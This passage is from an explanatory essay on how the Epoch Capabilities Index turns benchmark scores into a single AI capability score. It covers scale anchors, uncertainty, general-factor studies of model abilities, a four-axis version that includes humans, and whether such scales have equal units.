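Good predictions of benchmark scores would be less useful if companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had cited in their own publications and from benchmarks that none of them had cited. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, about a fifth of what the best models gained in a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap of that size, so it may be due to chance. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, and could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch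 AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively than others. If so, the index would overrate those models.

### The present index

The ECI is Epoch's continually updated version of this work. Google DeepMind paid for the original research, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product and links to its public code. In September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 benchmarks itself and takes the results of 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly old tests such as WinoGrande, it relies on what developers report. Developers can leave out bad results, which is one reason Epoch also uses sources that include them.

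Before the fit, Epoch adjusts the scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means the highest achievable result. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems outside the hardest tier, so the best achievable score was 57%, and a raw 40% becomes 70%. If a model has results at several settings, such as more or less time to reason, Epoch takes the best one on each benchmark. The index therefore estimates what a model can do at its best, which may be more than an ordinary user gets.

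The calculation uses one total score per benchmark, whereas ordinary IRT uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used totals because question-level results don't exist for many benchmarks. Using totals makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence. For example, FrontierMath's hardest tier enters the ECI separately from the other three, so a model can have two FrontierMath scores but only one for MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects with roughly 16,000 questions.

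Least squares gives one best value for each model. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values. It starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties within a very wide range as equally likely. A program then draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the actual scores better turn up more often. A model's ECI is the average of its capability over all these draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. If the formula is right, the model's true capability has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval.

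The new method also treats errors differently. A miss of ten percentage points is unremarkable for a model that should score 50%, but surprising for one that should score 99%. If μ is the expected score and s is a benchmark's typical error at 50%, the typical error elsewhere is

2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

If s is 10 percentage points, this is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own s, so a test with erratic results affects the index less than a consistent one.

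Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable a model is, as the ARC-AGI column shows for an ECI of 165. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. The rule could delay an ECI score for an exceptionally strong new model, because it might already score above 90% on most of the benchmarks people have run it on.

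### Why 14 ECI points are not an IQ gain

The Bayesian version fixes the zero point and the unit differently from the Rosetta Stone paper, but they remain a free choice. After the fit, Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With the Rosetta Stone capabilities, the conversion would be

ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − 1.81) ÷ (2.65 − 1.81)

The table applies it to the paper's figures and adds a scale that puts the same two models at 0 and 100.

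| | Rosetta Stone scale | Anchors at 130 and 150 | Anchors at 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 | −25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 100 |
| Yearly gain of the best models | 0.55 | 13 | 65 |

All three columns describe the same models and give the same predictions. Only the units differ, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a gain of 0.55 units a year on one scale is the same as a gain of 13 or 65 on the others.

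Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That this is close to the 15 points in a standard deviation of IQ is a coincidence of scaling, and it doesn't confirm Altman's remark. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about thirteen and a half months apart, would differ by 20 points. If it had chosen a difference of 10 points, the trend would be 7 points a year, and if it had chosen 40, the trend would be 28 points a year.

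Unlike IQ, the ECI has no sample of people to set the size of its points. Epoch could use the spread among models instead, but that depends on how many small, weak models companies happen to release and researchers test. Scores in the September 2026 ECI table ranged from 54, for a small model from 2023, to 162. Adding people to the scale is also difficult. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), it left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its single-score version. Ordinary people get nearly everything right on some of these benchmarks, where many models fail, but models do better than ordinary people on hard science questions.

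Epoch AI compares the purpose of the index to that of an IQ test, since both are meant to capture a broad ability behind many separate results. It calls the scale arbitrary and says that an ECI value, or the slope of a trend in ECI, means nothing by itself. A change in the slope can be meaningful, because the ratio between two slopes is the same whichever anchors are chosen. If the best models gain 6 points a year and later 14, the pace has risen by a factor of 2.3 on every scale in the table.

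Epoch also says that, in theory, a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, this means that a gain of ten ECI points always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark (the expected share of points won divided by the share lost) by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Whether such gains are also equal amounts of intelligence depends on the choice of the S-curve, which is an assumption about scores.

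### Missing scores and changing estimates

Gaps in the data are the main practical difficulty. The Policy Lab's rebuild of the index had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker, partly because it counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate test-takers. More seriously, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also reports that nobody had run the eight benchmarks most typical of old-fashioned question answering on any model released after mid-2024. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one therefore relies on models and benchmarks in between, as in the example with three models, and every step adds some error.

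The 90% intervals that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 scores show how uncertain the scores are. Epoch calculated them by refitting the index on 500 random resamples of the data, before it changed to the Bayesian method. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, scored 96, with an interval from 86 to 103. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. Its interval is narrow partly because GPT-5 is an anchor, fixed at 150 by definition with no interval, and a model that closely resembles it will have a narrow interval. Even among the newest models, the intervals can be wider than the differences between scores. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that table, 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but each model's interval was about six points wide. There is even less data for models from before 2023, and Epoch leaves them out of the regular index.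 Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which extended the scores back to December 2021, warned readers to treat the early estimates with caution.

Almost every model fails a new benchmark at first, which makes the benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. If the best model scores 2%, the formula puts the difficulty about 19 points above that model with a slope of 0.21, and about 49 points above it with a slope of 0.08. Nobody can tell which slope is right until some models do well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An overestimate also affects the trend, because the first model to do well on the benchmark gets too much credit until more results come in. Saturated tests can cause a similar error at the top of the range. If errors in the answer key hold every model at 95%, the formula treats the last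 5% as very hard questions unless someone has found and corrected for the errors.

Because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. The table compares the September 2026 scores with those in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025.

| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 | Change |
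|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Some of these changes may have arisen because the earlier fit included models from before 2023 and the later one didn't. Most are small compared with the intervals, though not compared with a year's progress. LLaMA-7B's distance from GPT-5, for example, shrank by 4.5 points, about a third of a year's progress at the recent pace.

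As an anchor, GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, so if it does badly on a newly added benchmark, the scores of other models across the scale change instead. On the Rosetta Stone scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart. If new data had reduced that gap to 0.80 and changed nothing else, the yearly gain of 0.55 units would have been 13.8 ECI points instead of 13.1, without any change in the frontier models' results. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchors.

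A forecast or limit stated in ECI points therefore needs to specify the edition of the index. A limit of 153 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 under the earlier scores, and both models under the later ones. The later scores also reversed the models' order, putting GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

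## Whether AI ability has one dimension or several

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, which works only if models differ mainly in how good they are overall. If some were much better at mathematics and others at writing, no single score could rank them properly. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

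People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation between scores on two tests. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation among people of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of mental tests. Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general intelligence, which he called g.

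### How one number summarises many tests

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores a single number can capture. To put the tests on the same scale, the researcher subtracts each test's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so that a model one standard deviation above average gets a 1. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation without correlating with the first. The process continues until there are as many components as tests.

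In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied the method to 19 models that all had results on the same five benchmarks. The table gives the paper's weights.

| Benchmark | Subject | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words | about 0.44 | 0.62 |
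| MATH | competition mathematics | about 0.44 | −0.43 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | about 0.44 | −0.56 |
| Share of variance | | 90% | 6.6% |

The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second measures whether it is better at routine tasks or at hard reasoning. A model that is one SD above average on all five benchmarks scores 0.46 + 0.45 + 3 × 0.44, or about 2.2, on the first component and almost zero on the second, because the second's positive and negative weights cancel. A model that is average on MMLU, one SD above average on programming and school arithmetic, and one SD below on MATH and GPQA Diamond scores about zero on the first component and 1.95 on the second. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation among these 19 models.

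That figure depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in their scores. With five unrelated tests it still explains 20%, because each component explains an equal fifth, and with four it explains 25%. A high share is therefore weaker evidence for a single dimension if it comes from a handful of benchmarks than from a dozen.

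Most of the larger studies of AI models use factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis. It sets aside the part of each test's variation that no other test shares, such as measurement error, then looks for common dimensions in the rest. The percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### A summary or a cause

A large first component shows that one number summarises the scores well, but not that a single ability produced them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how test scores could correlate in this way without any general intelligence.

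Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds, and that people's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test uses 500 of these processes, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, or half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. This is close to the average correlation between tests found in people. Yet with ten such tests, only about one of the 1,000 processes is used in all of them. In this model, the general factor is a real summary of how the scores correlate, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

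Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. More recent theories also do without a general ability. One is process-overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe in *What Is IQ?*

The same ambiguity exists for AI. If models have one underlying ability, improving it should also improve results on untested tasks. If high scores come from many separate improvements that good models happen to share, the average is still a fair summary of the tests in it, but a high average doesn't guarantee good results on other tasks. A good summary is enough to rank models on an index's own benchmarks, but not to support Altman's remark if "intelligence" is supposed to include tasks outside them.

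### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They kept only 591 because many were near-copies, which would have made the correlations look more certain than they were. All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people.

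The tests were less varied than those psychologists give to people. Most came from MMLU, and none involved pictures, short-term memory or speed. They were also unusually precise, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and precise tests correlate more strongly. Precision doesn't fully explain the result, because the average correlation on the six shortest tests was still 0.63. The lack of variety doesn't fully explain it either, because people's scores on purely verbal subtests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

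Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement. The models may have been trained on very similar problems, as they may have been for IQ tests. They could then score well on every test, just as a student who has studied every subject for years gets high marks in all of them.

Studies of newer models and harder benchmarks have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and correlated at more than 0.76 with every benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, covered 4,395 models and 19 groups of reasoning tasks. In a standard factor analysis,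 one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

The first component explains less of the variance when the set of benchmarks is broader. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of computer use, video and research mathematics. The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks' weights on it were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

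| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 on | principal components | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% |

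AI models' rankings on different kinds of benchmark correlate almost as strongly as their rankings on benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, then correlated each pair's rankings of the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

### Correlation without a common ability

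Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and this alone produces high correlations between benchmark scores. In a hypothetical example, five benchmarks measure five unrelated skills, and developers work on each skill separately, raising every score by 15 points a year. Individual models differ from the trend by a standard deviation of 5 points on each benchmark, but a model that is above the trend on one benchmark is no more likely to be above it on another.

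Over four years the trend adds 60 points, which gives the scores a variance of 60² ÷ 12, or 300. The individual differences add 5², or 25. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 300 ÷ 325, or 0.92, and the first component accounts for 94% of the variance. If the researcher includes only models released within the same six months, the correlation falls to 0.16 and the first component's share to 33%, although the skills are equally unrelated in both cases.

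Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so tests could differ more in how they rank them. Many pairs of benchmarks also have few models in common, with a minimum of five.

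Krakauer removed the time trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysing how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Without the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others, which would not be true of my imaginary developers' models.

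Model size is another possible cause. Companies release small and large models at the same time, and the large ones usually do better on every test. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

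Kearns then fitted a model that included size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. This produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, reasoning that calls for some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps. The split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns used the S-curve but left size out, so the choice of curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. The three factors could also correlate with each other, and all of them rose with size, so a broader common factor may still underlie them.

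If adding parameters makes a model better at everything, size may be one cause of a general ability rather than a rival explanation, much as training is one cause of an athlete's fitness.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had better data for separating these possibilities because they used answers to individual questions. They tested six structures on more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it still left some correlations between questions unexplained.

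The general factor rose reliably with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed. Training methods affected the benchmark-specific factors more than size did, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, models trained to follow instructions did much better on the factor for IFEval, which tests that skill, but worse on the factor for MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories.

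These differences matter most near the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of by average score, the overall order stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. Trends in AI ability usually follow the best models, so they are especially sensitive to the choice of summary score. Anyone could submit models to the leaderboard, and many submissions were modified versions of the same few models, so the order may change less among the major companies' own models.

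### Whether the general factor is weakening

A general factor could be strong in one period and weak in the next, so Krakauer divided models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
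| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every company improved its models the same way, by training larger ones on more data, and scores on all four benchmarks rose together. The factor weakened as companies began to specialise, especially once reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. These seemed to add a second dimension, which separated models that search deeply for an answer from those that rely on broad recall.

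If this is right, a single index describes models from 2023 better than models from 2025. A steady rise in the index could then hide rapid progress in reasoning and slower progress elsewhere.

The fall to 64% is very weak evidence, though, because the last group has only four models. Krakauer checked the earlier groups by shuffling the scores on each benchmark thousands of times, which removes any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, about one shuffle in twenty still produced a first component of 64% or more. Chance produces such figures more easily with four models, which were too few for Krakauer to run the test. The 64% could reflect a weakened general factor, no general factor, or a strong one that four unusual models happen to obscure. In the groups large enough to test, no second factor was stronger than chance would produce.

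The earlier fall is better supported. With GPQA Diamond added, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models, arguing that each period was too short for a time trend to matter. But the second period lasted thirteen months, about twice as long as the third, and MATH scores were rising by about 34 percentage points a year, so part of the 92% may come from the time trend.

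Saturation could also explain some of the decline. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Near a test's maximum, chance errors account for more of the remaining differences between models, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. When Krakauer pooled all the models instead of separating them by period, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance on the four original benchmarks throughout.

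Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other once the general factor is removed, and reads this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But the method makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The first component is nearly an equal average of the five benchmarks, so a model that scores above its own average on one must score below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. MATH paired with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

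### Claudiness

Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in its own larger collection of benchmarks. The second component in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gave positive weights to tests in which a model works through a task on a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest scores on this component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 had the lowest score.

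The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could blur or exaggerate a pattern. But the component matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and on models that carry out long tasks, so it is probably more than noise.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons the main dimension exists, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

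Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models equally outstanding at advanced mathematics. The large sums that companies spend on specialised training data also support it, though such data could improve performance on other tasks too. Researchers could investigate further by testing models on truly unusual tasks and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them.

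In the deep world, where one general ability underlies the scores, forecasters can use progress on today's benchmarks as a good guide to progress on tasks that don't have a benchmark yet. In the contingent world, where scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once, they can keep doing so only while developers have the money and data to work on every skill. A skill that nobody funds may not improve at all.

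### Putting people on the same scale

A single dimension describes differences among AI models reasonably well, but it fails when the comparison includes people. Most people do better than many models on visual puzzles and worse on graduate-level science. If one ability determined both results, whichever group had more of it would do better on both.

To allow for this, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuild of the Epoch index, published in September 2026, also has a version with four axes. It extends item response theory by giving each test-taker four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark four weights, w₁ to w₄:

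expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-curve as in Epoch's index. The weights are all positive, so an increase in any ability never lowers a score, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts in a field.

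The researchers found the axes by fitting the formula to the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The comparisons and forecasts in the table date from the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | probably above average people, below experts | level with experts in their field by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
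| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | above every tier | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (long tasks) | about level with skilled generalists | past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA (older tests) | below people, but no recent model tested | none |

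The results in this table don't support a single answer to whether AI has reached human level. AI's lead in science also means less than the axis's name suggests, because the benchmarks measure recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research in it. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts in the field scored 43%, but even an expert knows only part of a subject that broad.

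The fourth axis probably results from missing data. Only older models have taken the tests that define it most clearly, and those models already scored around 90% on most of them.

Missing data weakens the rest of the index too. The researchers had to estimate four abilities per test-taker instead of one, using the same grid of scores, which was only 6% full. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. Requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis still left two solutions. The runs produced the same axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new model in a family is likely to be better than the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between them.

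That assumption is reasonable when data is scarce, and strong contrary results can override it. But it builds an expectation of regular improvement into the estimates, so a smooth rise on one of these axes is weaker evidence of steady progress than a smooth rise in an index that ignores release dates.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, mainly by scoring them much lower on the agentic axis. These four runs fit the data equally well. In them, the best models would soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks but had not yet reached the average person on fluid intelligence. The forecasts in the table come from the other six runs and extend the trend of the previous year and a half in a straight line. The researchers' 95% intervals extend several years further.

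The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis fitted to the same data. But that data included people and the puzzles they find easy, so the improvement shows only that one axis is too few for people and models together, not that models alone need four.

### Why models are uneven

Models can also fail differently from people within one task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and eleven people a memory test in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The test-taker opens boxes one at a time until they find the token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good test-taker avoids boxes already ruled out.

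People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. When they received a record of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, but several couldn't use it and scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a written description along with the image, although the description contained no new information.

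Across the study's tests, the versions that were harder for people tended to be no harder for eight of the ten models, or even easier. For the other two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as closely as people's patterns matched each other. Eleven participants are too few to establish a human norm, but the finding fits the comparison of Claude 3 Opus with people on grid puzzles.

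Human ability is also uneven, but in a familiar way. Someone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions can almost certainly follow a simple visual pattern. Models acquire skills in a different order, which depends largely on what text exists and what developers choose to train, so a model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at one that people find easier.

A single axis can still work for comparing models with each other. Suppose an older model solves 30% of visual puzzles and 60% of science questions, a newer one solves 50% and 80%, and a typical person solves 95% and 30%. The newer model does better than the older one on both tests, so it scores higher overall with any positive weights. The person scores higher than the newer model if puzzles count for most of the score, but lower if science does. Models resemble each other because developers train them by similar methods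 on similar material, and a weakness they all share doesn't affect their order.

A single scale of AI ability would work less well if models stopped resembling each other. If one company concentrated on mathematics and another on office work, the top score could rise by the usual amount each year even though the models that held it were good at different things.

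## What a scale with equal units of intelligence would require

Ranking AI models correctly on a single score doesn't show how fast they improve. Judging whether progress was faster this year than last means comparing the sizes of two gains, which requires a scale with equal units.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can tell which is coldest and which is hottest. Numbering the bowls 1, 2 and 3 records that order, but so would 1, 2 and 50. These numbers form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of the temperatures but not the size of the differences between them.

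Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in the number are equal differences in the thing measured. Warming from 20°C to 30°C is half as large a change as warming from 100°C to 120°C. In Fahrenheit the two changes are 18 and 36 degrees, so one is still half the other. Because the zero is arbitrary, though, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Saying that one temperature is twice another requires a ratio scale such as Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero.

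An ordinal scale is enough to say that this year's best model beats last year's. Saying that progress was steady requires an interval scale, and saying that models became twice as intelligent requires a ratio scale.

The table shows what goes wrong without equal units. In one column, the best model's score rises by 14 points a year, from 120 to 162. The other two columns take the fraction of the way from 120 to 162 that the model has covered and either square it or take its square root. This stretches different parts of the scale but keeps both ends in place.

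| Year | Original scale | Stretched at the top | Stretched at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 134 | 125 | 144 |
| 2 | 148 | 139 | 154 |
| 3 | 162 | 162 | 162 |
| Yearly gains | 14, 14, 14 | 5, 14, 23 | 24, 10, 8 |

The four models rank in the same order in all three columns. If the scores reliably show only that order, progress across the models could equally well be described as steady, accelerating or slowing.

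### From test score to ability

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale of capability. To be one, a score would have to track the trait that the benchmark measures, and that trait would have to track what people care about.

Both links can be loose if the goal is only to rank people. Someone who beats another person on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. Comparing the sizes of gains requires both links to be almost exact. They are almost exact for sprinters, because someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Footballers' running speed can be timed just as precisely, and faster players are better if all else is equal, but nobody would say that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

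Lewis gives two tasks in which the same success rate has very different value. An autopilot that gets 99% of its decisions right is useless, because nearly all the value comes from removing the last errors, so a rise from 0% to 1% adds almost nothing. For a program that attempts scientific breakthroughs, that same rise provides almost all the value, since succeeding in 1% of attempts is extraordinary and a higher rate is a bonus. Adding up such percentages can't produce equal units of usefulness, however precise the tests are.

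### How the curve sets the units

The Epoch Capabilities Index converts benchmark scores into capability with an S-shaped curve, known as the link function. Lewis's main objection is that this curve, which Epoch chose by convention, determines how large each gain is.

Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The table gives the gain in capability at each step under three possible curves, with the first gain set to 1. On the straight line, every percentage point represents the same gain. The fat-tailed (Cauchy) curve approaches 100% much more slowly than Epoch's S-curve, so the last few points represent a larger gain.

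| Rise in score | Straight line | Epoch's S-curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

With the S-curve, progress is steady. With the straight line it slows down, and with the fat-tailed curve it accelerates.

Good data can sometimes settle which curve is right. According to Lewis, chess officials replaced the bell curve with the S-curve in their ratings because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted. Benchmark results near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, are too sparse and noisy to settle the question. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at both ends fits their data about as well as the S-curve.

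The choice of curve matters less when many benchmarks overlap. Suppose a new benchmark appears every year and the best model climbs from 20% to 80% on it. Whichever curve Epoch uses, each climb counts as the same gain, so the total rises steadily. But this works only if every benchmark covers an equally wide range of ability, and WeirdML, for example, covers a much wider range than ARC-AGI. Each benchmark's slope is supposed to correct for this difference, but Epoch can estimate the slopes only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, shifted and stretched.

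Lewis calls that assumption dubious, and the way people build benchmarks gives a reason to agree. If a model solves every question below a certain difficulty and none above it, its score is the share of questions below that difficulty. The benchmark's curve then depends entirely on how many easy, medium and hard questions the makers included. A test with many easy questions, many very hard ones and few in between would have a flat stretch in the middle. The makers of a programming test and a set of visual puzzles need not choose the same mix.

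If each benchmark may have its own curve, the units disappear. Call benchmark b's curve g_b, so that a model of capability C has an expected score of g_b(C). Now stretch the capability scale in any way that preserves the order, turning C into f(C), and adjust each curve to undo the stretch:

g_b(C) = g_b(f⁻¹(f(C)))

Every expected score stays the same, so no amount of benchmark data could support the original scale over the stretched one. Psychologists use such models, called Mokken scaling, when ranking people is enough.

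If the fitted slopes don't fully correct for benchmarks that cover ever narrower ranges of ability, the index could rise steadily even while progress slows. The opposite error could hide an acceleration. Lewis suspects that something similar explains part of an apparent speed-up in 2024.

Many users found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but on Ho and colleagues' index it was possibly twice as large. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models were unreliable because data was scarce. Lewis argues that the sizes of the gaps come from the assumptions in the formula, so there was never a good reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. All three explanations are plausible, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them without an independent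 measure of the gaps.

### Michell's challenge to psychology

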